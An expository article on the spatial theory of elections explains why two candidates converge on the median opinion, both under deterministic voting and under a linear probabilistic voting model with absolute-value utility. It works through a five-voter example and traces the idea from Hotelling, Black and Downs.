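# Why candidates converge to the median opinion when voters choose probabilistically

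## Opinions on a line and the Median Voter Theorem

The spatial theory of elections is a branch of political science and economics that treats political opinions as points on a line, usually running from left to right. Candidates compete for votes by choosing positions on the line. According to the Median Voter Theorem, the theory's best-known result, if everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates, both candidates end up at the median opinion, which has as many voters on its left as on its right. Voters in this account support the nearer candidate with certainty, whether that candidate is slightly nearer or much nearer.

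In a second family of models, a candidate's position only raises or lowers the chance of getting each person's vote. Candidates still go to the median if the chance of a vote rises in proportion to a difference in utility (a number for how much a voter likes a position) and utility falls in proportion to the position's distance from the voter's own opinion. This is not obvious, because voters far out on one side, whom a candidate in the first account can often ignore, now respond a little to every move, which might be expected to draw candidates to some kind of average instead.

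### The terms, and five voters

A citizen's opinion, x, is the position on the line that the citizen likes best. Much of the literature calls this the citizen's "ideal point". A candidate's position is y, and the electorate is everyone entitled to vote.

A median opinion, m, is a position with at least half the electorate at or to its left and at least half at or to its right. If five citizens have opinions 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, then m = 0.3, since three citizens are at or to the left of 0.3 and three are at or to the right (the citizen at 0.3 counts both times). The mean is 2.2/5 = 0.44. It is to the right of the median because 0.8 and 1.0 are farther from the median than 0 and 0.1 are. If the citizen at 1.0 moved to 5, the mean would rise to 1.24 and the median would stay at 0.3.

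Under deterministic voting, a citizen always votes for the candidate whose position they prefer, and tosses a coin if the two are equally good. Under probabilistic voting, the candidates' positions determine only the probability that a citizen votes for each of them. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, writes both in the same notation by giving each voter a probability of voting for the first candidate. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1 under probabilistic voting, but only 0, 1 or, for an indifferent voter, 1/2 under deterministic voting. In one interpretation Duggan offers, the probabilities reflect what the candidates do not know about the voters, who may already have decided how to vote.

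A candidate's vote share is the expected fraction of the whole electorate that votes for that candidate. The margin is the candidate's expected votes minus the opponent's. Suppose the five citizens vote for the first candidate with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and otherwise for the second. The first candidate then expects 2.8 votes, a vote share of 56 per cent, and the margin is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. If nobody abstains, the margin equals twice the candidate's expected votes minus the number of voters, so the same positions maximise both vote share and margin. If citizens can abstain, different positions can maximise the two.

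In game theory, a candidate's best reply is the position that serves them best against a given position of the opponent. A dominant position is a best reply to every position the opponent might take. An equilibrium here means a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which is a pair of positions that are best replies to each other, so neither candidate gains by moving alone.

### The theorem and its proof

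*Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne, 1995) sets out the assumptions behind the theorem. Positions lie on a single line. Two candidates choose their positions at the same time, knowing the voters' opinions. They care only about the result, preferring a win to a tie and a tie to a loss. Every citizen votes for the candidate he or she prefers.

The remaining assumption is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that a citizen prefers the nearer of two positions on the same side of their opinion. Single-peakedness alone doesn't determine which of two positions on opposite sides the citizen prefers. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, distinguishes single-peakedness from the stronger assumption that a citizen always prefers the nearer position, regardless of side. The proof is easiest to see with the stronger assumption.

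The candidates hold positions y₁ and y₂, with y₁ to the left. Citizens to the left of the midpoint, (y₁ + y₂)/2, are nearer to y₁ and vote for the first candidate, while those to the right vote for the second. The candidate with more citizens on their side of the midpoint therefore wins.

If one candidate stands at the median m and the other stands to the right of it, the midpoint between them also lies to the right of m. Everyone whose opinion is at m or to its left therefore votes for the candidate at m, and by the definition of a median these voters make up at least half the electorate. If the number of voters n is odd, at least half means at least (n + 1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument applies to an opponent on the left, so the candidate at the median beats an opponent anywhere else.

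In the five-voter electorate, suppose one candidate takes the median, 0.3, and the other takes the mean, 0.44. The midpoint is 0.37, so the citizens at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 vote for the median, those at 0.8 and 1.0 vote for the mean, and the median wins by three votes to two. It also wins three to two against 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The citizens at 0.8 and 1.0 are much further from 0.3 than the others are, but this makes no difference because each citizen's vote counts equally.

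We still have to show that both candidates end up at m. Osborne starts from the fact that a candidate can always tie by copying the opponent. Neither candidate therefore loses in equilibrium, so every equilibrium is a tie. But if the candidates tie without both being at m, either one could move to m and win outright. So the only equilibrium has both at the median. For a candidate who cares only about winning, the median is also dominant, because it beats every other position and ties against itself, which is the best any position can do against an opponent at the median.

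The midpoint assumption simplifies the argument but isn't necessary. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences are enough, however asymmetric they are. A citizen whose favorite position is at or to the left of m prefers m to any position further right, because m is the closer of two positions on the same side, so the vote count is unchanged. For a continuous electorate, Osborne adds the technical condition that the asymmetry must be limited. Otherwise, all the citizens between the two candidates might prefer the same one, and a candidate away from the median could survive in equilibrium.

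If citizens always prefer the nearer position, the candidate closer to the median wins, even when neither stands on it. *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates* (Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof for a continuous electorate. If the left-hand candidate is closer, the midpoint between the two candidates falls to the right of the median, so more than half the electorate lies to the left of the midpoint and votes for that candidate. The median voter's choice therefore decides the election.

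This also explains how candidates who start far apart could arrive at the median without aiming for it. Hindmoor's textbook chapter *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* describes the process as leapfrogging. If the candidates start at 0.1 and 0.8 in the five-voter electorate, the left-hand candidate is nearer to 0.3 and wins three to two. The right-hand candidate then moves to 0.4 and takes the lead by winning the voter at 0.3. The left-hand candidate wins that voter back by moving to 0.25. Once the right-hand candidate moves to exactly 0.3, the left-hand candidate can avoid defeat only by moving there too.

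### An even number of voters

Without the citizen at 1.0, four remain, at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Every position from 0.1 to 0.3 is then a median. Miller shows that, with an even number of voters, the positions that no other position can beat form an interval between the two middle opinions. One position beats all the others only if those two opinions coincide.

Candidates therefore no longer have to take the same position in equilibrium. One can take 0.1 and the other 0.3; they tie two to two, and neither can do better by moving. A candidate outside the interval can be beaten. For example, a candidate at 0.45 ties against 0.1, because the midpoint of 0.275 still leaves two voters on each side, but loses three to one against 0.3. In a large electorate, the two middle opinions will usually be so close together that the interval hardly matters. Osborne avoids the interval by assuming a continuous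 electorate whose opinions fill an unbroken stretch of the line, which guarantees a single median.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Some of the assumptions can be dropped with little effect on the result. According to Osborne, both candidates still choose the median if they announce their positions one after the other. Duggan reports that under deterministic voting the result holds even when candidates care about policy and not about office, provided that the median lies between their preferred policies.

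The theorem does depend on positions lying on a single line. When they vary in two or more respects, such as taxes and immigration, an unbeaten position exists only if voters' preferences balance exactly around it, and Duggan notes that an arbitrarily small change in preferences can destroy the balance. The theorem also requires exactly two candidates. If two stand at 0.3 in the five-voter electorate and a third enters at 0.35, the third gets the votes of the citizens at 0.8 and 1.0, and the other two share the remaining three votes.

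Miller (2004), in *Party Competition for Votes*, reprints a longer list of fifteen assumptions compiled by the political scientist Bernard Grofman. They include a single round of voting, a single constituency and voters who look no further than the next election. Grofman thinks that dropping almost any of them will produce some divergence between the parties. Hindmoor cites surveys of manifestos and of policy in office which show that real parties keep distinct programmes even when they borrow from each other. It is therefore safer to use the theorem to explain why parties are drawn towards the median than to predict that two parties will become identical.

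### Firms, committees and parties

Three authors usually share the credit for the theorem, and they worked on different problems.

The economist Harold Hotelling modelled competition between two shops in *Stability in Competition* (1929). Buyers live evenly spaced along a line, such as the main street of a town, and pay to carry their purchases home. Both shops sell the same good, and each buyer goes to whichever is cheaper once carriage is included. If one shop's location is fixed and the other seller is free to choose, the second seller sets up as close as possible to the first, on the side with more customers. Buyers would be better off with the shops a quarter of the way in from each end. Hotelling saw the same tendency towards sameness in cider, churches and the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties, where "any radical departure would lose many votes".

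Hotelling's political remark takes up about a page and contains no theorem about medians. Hindmoor points out that Hotelling neither placed parties on a left–right scale nor mentioned a median voter. His buyers are evenly spaced, so the middle of the street is both the mean and the median, and the example cannot separate the two. Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and he recognised that when the shops stand side by side, no buyers are left between them to soften a price war. D'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that the 1929 paper's argument for the "principle of minimum differentiation", the supposed tendency of firms to cluster, is invalid. Their correction does not affect the voting theorem, because candidates charge no prices and the head-count at the midpoint does not involve any.

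Duncan Black arrived at the median result by studying committees. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, describes Black's aim as bringing two ideas from economics into politics, preference schedules and equilibrium. In Black's 1948 paper the options, whether motions or candidates, are given from the start, and nobody picks a position to win votes. As Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, summarises it, a committee votes on each motion against every other, and the members have single-peaked preferences over something like the legal school-leaving age. The motion at the median of the members' peaks wins a simple majority against any rival, which is proved by counting the members on either side of that peak. No group of members can get a motion they like better by voting against their real preferences. When the number of members is even, the two middle motions may tie, and the chair decides.

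Black's theorem identifies the option that defeats all others, but it does not by itself show that vote-seeking candidates will adopt it. Duggan supplies this step for deterministic voting with an odd number of voters. Two candidates who want office have an equilibrium if and only if some position is unbeaten, and in that equilibrium both candidates adopt that position.

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) treats a party as a team of people who want the income, prestige and power of office and who make policy only to gain votes. He took the line from Hotelling, marked it from 0 to 100 and gave voters single-peaked preferences along it. Two parties that start at 25 and 75 both move to 50 if most voters are near the centre. Downs expected convergence only for some distributions of opinion, because he allowed extremists to abstain when the parties became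 too similar, though textbooks attach his name to convergence in general.

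## The utility-difference model of how people vote

In a utility-difference model, a citizen's voting probabilities depend on how much more utility they get from one candidate's position than from the other's. The median result relies on the linear version, in which the chance of voting for a candidate rises in proportion to that candidate's utility advantage.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2018), in *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections*, define the linear version in one equation, building on work by Jeffrey Banks and John Duggan. A citizen has opinion x, and the candidates stand at y₁ and y₂. Let p be the probability that the citizen votes for the first candidate minus the probability that the citizen votes for the second. Then

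p = u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂).

This example uses the same five citizens, with opinions 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. They have absolute-value utility, u = −a|y − x|, which falls in proportion to distance. The positive number a measures how sharply they react to distance. With a = 1 and candidates at 0.2 and 0.6, the equation gives these values. The last column assumes that everyone votes.

| Opinion | Utility of 0.2 | Utility of 0.6 | Difference, p | Chance of voting for 0.2 |
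|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

In this model the size of utility differences matters, whereas under deterministic voting only the order of a citizen's preferences did. Doubling every utility would leave each citizen's favourite unchanged but double every p in the table. Utilities are therefore measured in units of probability.

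### How wide the range of opinion can be

Since p is a difference between two probabilities, it must lie between −1 and 1. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore require that no citizen's utilities for two available positions differ by more than 1.

Under absolute-value utility, the difference is largest for a citizen who has both candidates on the same side, where it equals a times the distance between them. If candidates can stand anywhere in the range of opinion, that range can be at most 1/a wide. The five-voter electorate, with a = 1 and opinions from 0 to 1, is exactly at this limit. On a scale from 0 to 100, like the one Downs used, a could be at most 0.01. If everyone votes, a candidate who moves by one point then changes a citizen's chance of voting for them by at most half a percentage point.

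So either opinions span a narrow range or voters react weakly to distance. Even when a is as large as the bound allows, a citizen's vote is certain only if the candidates are at opposite ends of the range and the citizen's opinion is also at one end. With candidates at 0 and 1, a citizen at 0.1 has p = 0.8. If this citizen is sure to vote, they still have a 10 per cent chance of voting for the candidate at 1.

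It is hard to believe that a committed partisan votes this way. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept that the model may not describe individual behaviour accurately and note that it cannot describe deterministic voting at all. They defend it as a way to study how an election's outcome responds to the electorate's opinions.

### Where the probabilities can come from

One justification for the equation is that people also care about things other than positions, such as a candidate's party or character, so they may vote for the candidate whose position they like less.

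Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, gives each citizen a private bias of this kind. The citizen adds up the utility of a candidate's position and whatever else they like about the candidate, and votes for the candidate with the higher total. Only the net bias matters. Call it b, and let it be positive if it favours the second candidate. The citizen then votes for the first candidate if

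b ≤ u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂).

The candidates know the utilities but not the bias b, so they can only calculate the probability that b is small enough for the voter to choose the first candidate. Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2, and let d be the utility difference on the right-hand side. The voter chooses the first candidate when b is between −1 and d, an interval of length 1 + d. The probability of a vote for the first candidate is therefore (1 + d)/2, and for the second it is (1 − d)/2. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives d, which is the linear model.

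The citizen at 0 in the table, for example, gets 0.4 more utility from the first candidate's position. This citizen votes for the second candidate only if b exceeds 0.4, which happens with probability 0.3.

Duggan calls this special case the uniform additive bias model. Because the biases are uniformly distributed, equal gains in utility always win over equal numbers of voters. If small biases were more common than large ones, the same gain would win more votes from citizens who were nearly indifferent than from citizens who already leaned heavily one way. The probability of voting for a candidate would then be a curved function of the utility difference.

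The private bias also helps interpret the bound, since utility differences stay within 1 if the largest possible bias can outweigh any disagreement about positions. More generally, if b is uniform between −α and α, then p = d/α, so p depends on how much positions matter relative to the spread of the biases. The bound can therefore hold even when opinions range widely, as long as personal and party loyalties vary widely enough.

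The economists Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) reached a similar condition in an early paper on this kind of model, *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*. In their model, two parties compete by redistributing money between socio-economic groups whose members also have party preferences. An equilibrium exists if these preferences show enough "stochastic heterogeneity".

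### Whose uncertainty the probabilities express

A 70 per cent chance that a citizen will vote for a candidate can mean that the citizen is undecided, or only that the candidates know too little about the citizen to predict the vote. The private-bias derivation fits the second reading better, because each citizen in it knows their own bias and votes for the candidate they prefer.

A candidate choosing a position makes the same calculation whether the probabilities express ignorance of citizens' biases or wavering by the citizens themselves. If they express ignorance, a candidate who learned every citizen's bias could predict every vote, and voting would be deterministic again. But no survey could make votes fully predictable if citizens are wavering.

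An election result can be predictable even when each vote is uncertain. De Donder and Gallego (2017) point out in *Electoral Competition and Party Positioning* that if the biases are independent and the electorate is large, the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. Suppose a million citizens vote and the first candidate's expected vote share is 52 per cent, as in the table. The candidate's expected total is 520,000 votes, which is 20,000 more than half. The standard deviation is at most 500, so the candidate is practically certain to win. The result becomes uncertain only if the electorate is small or if something, such as a scandal, shifts many people's biases together.

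Because citizens' biases are private, a small change in a candidate's position changes each voting probability only slightly. The probabilities could jump if the candidates knew these biases but were unsure about citizens' opinions. Two candidates at the same position would then split the vote evenly, but if one moved slightly to the left, that candidate would win everybody whose opinion turned out to lie further left. Duggan treats this case as a separate model.

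### The margin splits into two terms

The first candidate's margin is the sum of p over all citizens. Write U(y) for the sum of all citizens' utilities from position y. Because each p is a difference between two utilities, the sum can be rearranged:

margin = Σ [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] = U(y₁) − U(y₂).

The bottom row of the table shows this for the five voters. Their utilities for the position 0.2 add up to −1.8 and those for 0.6 add up to −2.0, so the margin is 0.2.

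Each candidate controls only their own term. The first candidate therefore does best by choosing the y₁ that maximizes U(y₁), wherever the opponent stands. For example, moving from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the sum of utilities to −1.9, which reduces the first candidate's margin by 0.1 whether the opponent is at 0.6, 0.8 or anywhere else.

The second candidate wants the margin to be as small as possible, and so wants to make U(y₂) as large as possible. Both candidates therefore want the position with the highest sum of utilities, which Duggan calls the utilitarian point. This position is dominant for a candidate who maximises their own margin, so two such candidates are in equilibrium when both stand there. If several positions share the highest sum, the candidates can choose different ones, and the expected margin is still zero.

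This argument requires only that U have a maximum, which it does if utility is continuous and the candidates choose from a closed interval. To allow more general distributions of bias, Duggan and Osborne both make the stronger assumption that utility is smooth and strictly concave, meaning that its graph has no corners and no straight stretches. They then show that if an equilibrium exists away from the edges of the policy space, both candidates take the same position. That position is the utilitarian point if all citizens' biases have the same distribution. Osborne knows of no general result that guarantees an equilibrium when candidates maximise their chance of winning. Absolute-value utility doesn't meet the smoothness and concavity conditions, since its graph has straight sides and a corner at the citizen's opinion, and Osborne handles it separately in an exercise. The corner makes no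 difference in the linear model, because the margin splits into a separate term for each candidate whatever shape utility has.

The argument also doesn't require opinions to lie on a line. It works just as well if candidates choose positions on taxes and immigration at once, where the Median Voter Theorem usually fails. In a textbook that De Donder and Gallego quote, Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini write that private-bias models are popular in economics for this reason. But De Donder and Gallego also report that researchers had not used these models to explain parties' positions in real elections, partly because the models predict that the parties will adopt the same platform.

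The splitting depends on linearity. The opponent's position can affect a candidate's best reply if the response is curved, if it depends on the ratio of the two utilities, or if utility differences exceed the bound and the probabilities are held at 0 or 1.

One of Osborne's examples shows that an equilibrium can exist even when the bound is violated to some extent. Three citizens have opinions −1, −1 and 2, candidates can stand anywhere from −3 to 3, and utility falls with the square of distance. The sum of utilities is highest at 0. For the response to be linear everywhere, the biases would have to range from −25 to 25, because the citizen at 2 gets 25 units more utility from position 2 than from position −3. Yet both candidates standing at 0 is an equilibrium if the biases range at least from about −2.4 to 2.4, and only then. Osborne's candidates maximise their chance of winning, so the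 threshold would not be exactly the same for candidates who maximise their margin.

### What is utilitarian about the utilitarian point

Duggan prefers the term "utilitarian point" to the more common "utilitarian optimum" because the latter could wrongly suggest that competition for votes makes society as well off as possible. The utilities in the sum measure how citizens' votes respond to candidates' positions, so a citizen who would suffer badly under one candidate but votes mainly out of party loyalty contributes little to the sum.

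Suppose one citizen's bias is uniform between −1 and 1 and another's is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The same utility difference changes the second citizen's voting probabilities twice as much, so candidates give that citizen's utility twice the weight. More generally, De Donder and Gallego state that the equilibrium position maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each citizen's weight is the probability density of their bias at zero. Candidates therefore give the most weight to the people who are easiest to sway, and there is no moral reason why these people's interests should count for more.

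### When one candidate has an advantage

So far the two candidates have been equally popular apart from their positions. Now suppose that everyone also leans towards the first candidate by the same amount c, perhaps because that candidate seems more competent. De Donder and Gallego call such a shared advantage valence. Each citizen's p becomes c + u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂), and with n citizens the margin becomes

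margin = nc + U(y₁) − U(y₂).

The new term does not depend on either candidate's position, so both candidates still do best at the utilitarian point. With c = 0.1, the first candidate's margin in the five-voter example rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and with full turnout their expected votes rise from 2.6 to 2.85. Moving from 0.2 to 0.1 would still reduce the margin by exactly 0.1. The same result holds if the constant differs from citizen to citizen, because the sum of the constants still does not depend on the candidates' positions.

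The advantage lowers the largest utility difference the model allows, because the size of c plus that difference must be at most 1. If c = 0.1 and candidates can stand anywhere from 0 to 1, then a can be at most 0.9.

Under deterministic voting, the same kind of advantage makes the candidates' positions less predictable. In another of Osborne's exercises, every citizen gets a fixed amount of extra utility from the first candidate, and the candidates care only about winning. With absolute-value utility, a = 1, extra utility of 0.1 and a median opinion of 0.3, the first candidate wins from any position between 0.2 and 0.4. The second candidate then loses wherever they stand, so they have no reason to choose the median.

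### Full turnout and abstention

The equation fixes only the difference between two probabilities, and the same difference can arise in several ways. The citizen at 0, who has p = 0.4, might vote for the first candidate with probability 0.7 and for the second with probability 0.3, or vote for the first with probability 0.4 and otherwise stay home. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam write that not voting is equivalent to preferring both candidates equally.

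Kamada and Kojima (2013), in *The equivalence between costly and probabilistic voting models*, compare models in which some people abstain because voting is costly with models in which everyone votes but preferences are partly random. They prove that for any two-candidate model of either kind, some model of the other kind gives the candidates the same chances of winning at every pair of positions.

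With full turnout, the first candidate's vote share follows directly from the margin:

vote share = 1/2 + margin/(2n).

In the five-voter example this is 1/2 + 0.2/10, or 52 per cent. The formula no longer holds if people can abstain. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), the cost of voting is enough to draw candidates who maximise vote share away from the median.

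## Why absolute-value utility makes the median the best position

In the linear utility-difference model, a candidate does best at the position with the highest sum of utilities, wherever the opponent stands. With absolute-value utility, that sum is

U(y) = −a Σ|y − x| = −aD(y),

where D(y) is the total distance from y to the opinions of all citizens. Because a is positive, the sum of utilities is highest where the total distance is lowest. The first candidate's margin becomes

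margin = a[D(y₂) − D(y₁)],

so the candidate with the smaller total distance expects more votes.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam cover the step from here to the median in a parenthesis, because statisticians have long known that the median minimises average distance. Most other people would probably guess the mean. Hanley, Joseph and colleagues (2001), in *Visualizing the Median as the Minimum-Deviation Location*, imagine someone waiting for the next of three lifts, unevenly spaced along a wall. The shortest average walk starts from the median position, but they expect many students to think it starts from the mean, which instead minimises the average squared distance.

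### Counting the citizens on each side

Suppose a candidate at y takes a small step to the right, of length s, without passing anyone's opinion. The candidate is now farther by s from every citizen at or to the left of y, and nearer by s to every citizen on the right. If there are L citizens in the first group and R in the second, then

change in D = s(L − R), and change in margin = as(R − L).

As the candidate moves right, the margin gains *a* per unit of movement from every citizen on the right and loses *a* from every citizen on the left, no matter how far away they are. If everyone votes, a move of distance *s* changes each citizen's probability of voting for the candidate by *as*/2, half the change in the margin, because the margin counts both the vote the candidate gains and the vote the opponent loses.

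Suppose the candidate starts at a median, m. At least half the electorate is at or to the left of m, so L is at least as large as R and a step right cannot reduce the total distance. Later steps cannot reduce it either, because L can only grow and R can only shrink as the candidate moves right. The same argument applies to moves left, so no position has a smaller total distance than m. If the number of citizens, n, is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 of them are at or to the left of m, so any move right strictly increases the total distance. The same is true of any move left, so the median is the only best position.

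For the five citizens at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, the counts are as follows.

| Candidate's position | Citizens to the left | Citizens to the right | Change in total distance per unit moved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Between 0.8 and 1.0 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The total distance falls from 2.2 at position 0 to 1.9 at 0.1 and 1.7 at 0.3. It then rises to 2.2 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 1.0.

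The last column never contains a zero, so setting the derivative to zero would not find the minimum. At 0.3 the slope jumps from −1 to +1. In *A Simple Noncalculus Proof That the Median Minimizes the Sum of the Absolute Deviations* (1990), Schwertman, Gilks and Cameron warn that this approach is difficult because the total distance has no derivative at any data point and the number of points on each side changes as the position moves.

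### Pairing the citizens off

Schwertman and colleagues avoid derivatives by pairing the leftmost point with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on inwards. From any position between the two members of a pair, the distances to them add up to the gap between them. From outside the pair, the sum is larger by twice the distance to the nearer member. The median minimises the total distance because it lies inside every pair.

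In the five-voter electorate, the voters at 0 and 1.0 form one pair and those at 0.1 and 0.8 form another, which leaves the voter at 0.3 unpaired. The gaps within the pairs are 1.0 and 0.7, so the total distance from 0.3 is 1.0 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.7.

Pairing also shows the source of a candidate's margin. Suppose a = 1 and one candidate is at the median, 0.3, while the other is at the mean, 0.44. The citizens at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 each get 0.14 more utility from the median, and those at 0.8 and 1.0 each get 0.14 more from the mean. If everyone votes, each of the first three votes for the candidate at 0.3 with probability 0.57, and each of the other two with probability 0.43. The candidate at the median therefore expects 3 × 0.57 + 2 × 0.43 = 2.57 votes, against 2.43 for the opponent.

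The total distances give the same answer. The total is 1.84 from 0.44 and 1.7 from 0.3, so the margin is 1.84 − 1.7 = 0.14. Both candidates stand between the two members of each pair, so each pair's total distance is the same for both candidates, and the whole margin comes from the citizen at 0.3.

### An even number of citizens

Without the citizen at 1.0, the other four form two pairs, 0 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.3. Every position from 0.1 to 0.3 lies between the two citizens in each pair, so its total distance to the four citizens is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A candidate who moves within this interval gains as much from the two citizens on one side as they lose from the two on the other, so all positions in it are equally good.

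Two candidates can therefore stand at 0.1 and 0.3 in equilibrium, as they can under deterministic voting. Each citizen still prefers the nearer candidate. With a = 1, those at 0 and 0.1 vote for the left-hand candidate with probability 0.6, and those at 0.3 and 0.8 do so with probability 0.4.

Total distance rises as soon as a candidate moves outside the interval. At 0.45 it is 1.3, which is 1.0 plus twice the distance from 0.45 to 0.3. A candidate at 0.45 expects 1.85 votes against an opponent anywhere in the interval.

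### A continuous electorate

With very many citizens, it is easier to work with shares of the electorate. Let g(x) be the density of opinions at x, and let G(y) be the share of citizens whose opinions lie at or to the left of y. The average distance from a position y is

A(y) = ∫₋∞^y (y − x)g(x) dx + ∫_y^∞ (x − y)g(x) dx.

The first integral covers citizens to the left of y and the second covers those to the right. When y changes, both the distances and the limits of the integrals change, but the moving limits contribute nothing because a citizen exactly at y is at zero distance. As y increases, the distances in the first integral grow at rate 1 and those in the second shrink at rate 1. The derivative is therefore

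A′(y) = G(y) − [1 − G(y)] = 2G(y) − 1.

This is the share of the electorate to the left of y minus the share to the right, the continuous version of the earlier count. It is negative when G(y) is less than 1/2, zero when G(y) = 1/2, and positive when G(y) is greater than 1/2, so the average distance is smallest at the median. If opinions split into two equal halves with a gap between them, G equals 1/2 throughout the gap and every position in it is equally good.

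For opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives

A(y) = 1/4 + (y − 1/2)².

An example in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* can be used to check this against vote shares. Opinions and costs of voting are both evenly spread from 0 to 1. Citizens vote for the nearer candidate if the other is farther away by at least their cost of voting, so their probability of voting for the nearer candidate equals the difference between the two distances. This is the linear model with a = 1 and some abstention. Candidates at 0.3 and 0.8 get vote shares of 21.25 and 16.25 per cent. The average distances from these positions are 0.29 and 0.34, and their difference of 0.05 matches the gap of five percentage points between the vote shares.

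The formula also shows that a candidate gains less vote share by moving towards the median when already close to it. With a = 1 and full turnout, a candidate at 0.6 facing an opponent at 0.5 gets 49.5 per cent of the vote. In an electorate of a million, that is 5,000 votes short of half, so this candidate is almost certain to lose if citizens' biases are independent. But an event that shifts many people's biases together could easily change the vote share by more than half a percentage point. The median is still the best position in that case, but being slightly away from it would rarely decide the election.

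### Why distance drops out

With absolute-value utility, extreme opinions get no extra weight. Let y₁ be to the left of y₂, and take a citizen to the left of both. Their utility difference is

p = a[(y₂ − x) − (y₁ − x)] = a(y₂ − y₁).

A citizen's opinion x cancels out of the difference in utility between the two candidates when it lies to the left or right of both. Every citizen to the left of both therefore prefers the left candidate by the same amount, and every citizen to the right of both prefers the right candidate, at y₂, by that amount.

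For a citizen between the candidates, x does not cancel:

p = a[(y₂ − x) − (x − y₁)] = a(y₁ + y₂ − 2x).

A citizen's utility from the first candidate minus their utility from the second falls in a straight line from a(y₂ − y₁) at the first candidate's position to zero at the midpoint and −a(y₂ − y₁) at the second candidate's position. The slope is −2a because a citizen whose opinion is slightly farther right is both farther from the first candidate and nearer to the second.

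In the earlier example with a = 1 and candidates at 0.2 and 0.6, the chance of voting for the first candidate is therefore 0.7 for voters at or below 0.2, falls steadily to 0.3 for voters at 0.6, and stays at 0.3 for voters above that.

Suppose the first candidate moves from 0.2 to 0.25. The candidate's probability of getting each citizen's vote rises by 0.025 for those at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, and falls by 0.025 for those at 0 and 0.1. The citizens at 0.8 and 1.0 still prefer the opponent, but they respond as much as the citizen at 0.3, who is between the candidates.

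Hanley and colleagues quote an equation from the statistician Harald Cramér that shows how large the median's advantage is. For a position c to the right of the median m in a continuous electorate,

A(c) = A(m) + 2 ∫ₘᶜ (c − x)g(x) dx.

The integral covers only citizens between m and c because only they keep the two halves of the electorate from offsetting each other. Everyone to the left of m prefers m by a(c − m). If everyone to the right of m preferred c by the same amount, the two halves would cancel exactly. Citizens to the right of c do prefer it by that amount, but those between m and c fall short of it by 2a(c − x), and these shortfalls add up to the median's margin.

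### Moving an extreme opinion

If the citizen at 1.0 moves to 0.85, the mean falls from 0.44 to 0.41. The total distance from 0.3 falls from 1.7 to 1.55, compared with 1.66 from the new mean, and 0.3 remains the best position because there are still two citizens on each side of it. A candidate at 0.3 still beats one at 0.44 by 0.14, because the citizen who moved is still to the right of both and prefers 0.44 by the same amount as before.

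Moving the citizen outwards makes no difference either. If the candidates stay between 0 and 1, a citizen at 5 has the same voting probabilities as one at 1.0, even with a = 1. The best position changes only if the citizen crosses it. If the citizen at 1.0 moved to 0.2, the median would become 0.2.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam measure this influence by the representation of an opinion, which is how far the election outcome shifts when one citizen's opinion changes, divided by the size of that change. If the citizen at 0.3 moves to 0.35, the best position also moves to 0.35, so that citizen's representation is 1. Small changes in any of the other four opinions don't move the best position, so those citizens' representation is zero. In a continuous electorate, all the representation is also at the median.

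The other citizens still affect the outcome through which side of the median they are on. If the citizen at 1.0 left the electorate, every position from 0.1 to 0.3 would be tied for best. But a citizen at 0.31 has the same effect as one at 1.0. Under quadratic utility, where utility falls with the square of distance, the more distant citizen would respond more strongly and the best position would be the mean.

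### The premises

The argument that both candidates go to the median rests on six premises:

1. Opinions and positions lie on a single line, and both candidates are free to stand at the median.
2. Each citizen's utility falls in proportion to distance, at the same rate in both directions.
3. This rate, a, is the same for every citizen.
4. The probability that a citizen votes for the first candidate minus the probability that they vote for the second equals the utility difference, apart from a constant that does not depend on positions.
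5. Utility differences are small enough for every voting probability to stay between 0 and 1. Without a constant advantage for either candidate, this holds if the available positions span at most 1/a.
6. There are two candidates, and each maximises their own margin. If everyone votes, maximising vote share comes to the same thing.

Premises 4 to 6 imply that each candidate should maximise the sum of voters' utilities, whatever the opponent does. Under premises 2 and 3, this means minimising the total distance to voters' preferred positions, and on a single line the median does that. The median is therefore a dominant position. If it is unique, both candidates choose it in the only equilibrium.

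Premise 2 makes the median the best position, because premises 4 to 6 do not specify the shape of utility. *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks and Duggan, 2005) relates equilibria to a weighted sum of utilities in a much wider class of models, and derives the "mean voter" result as a special case.

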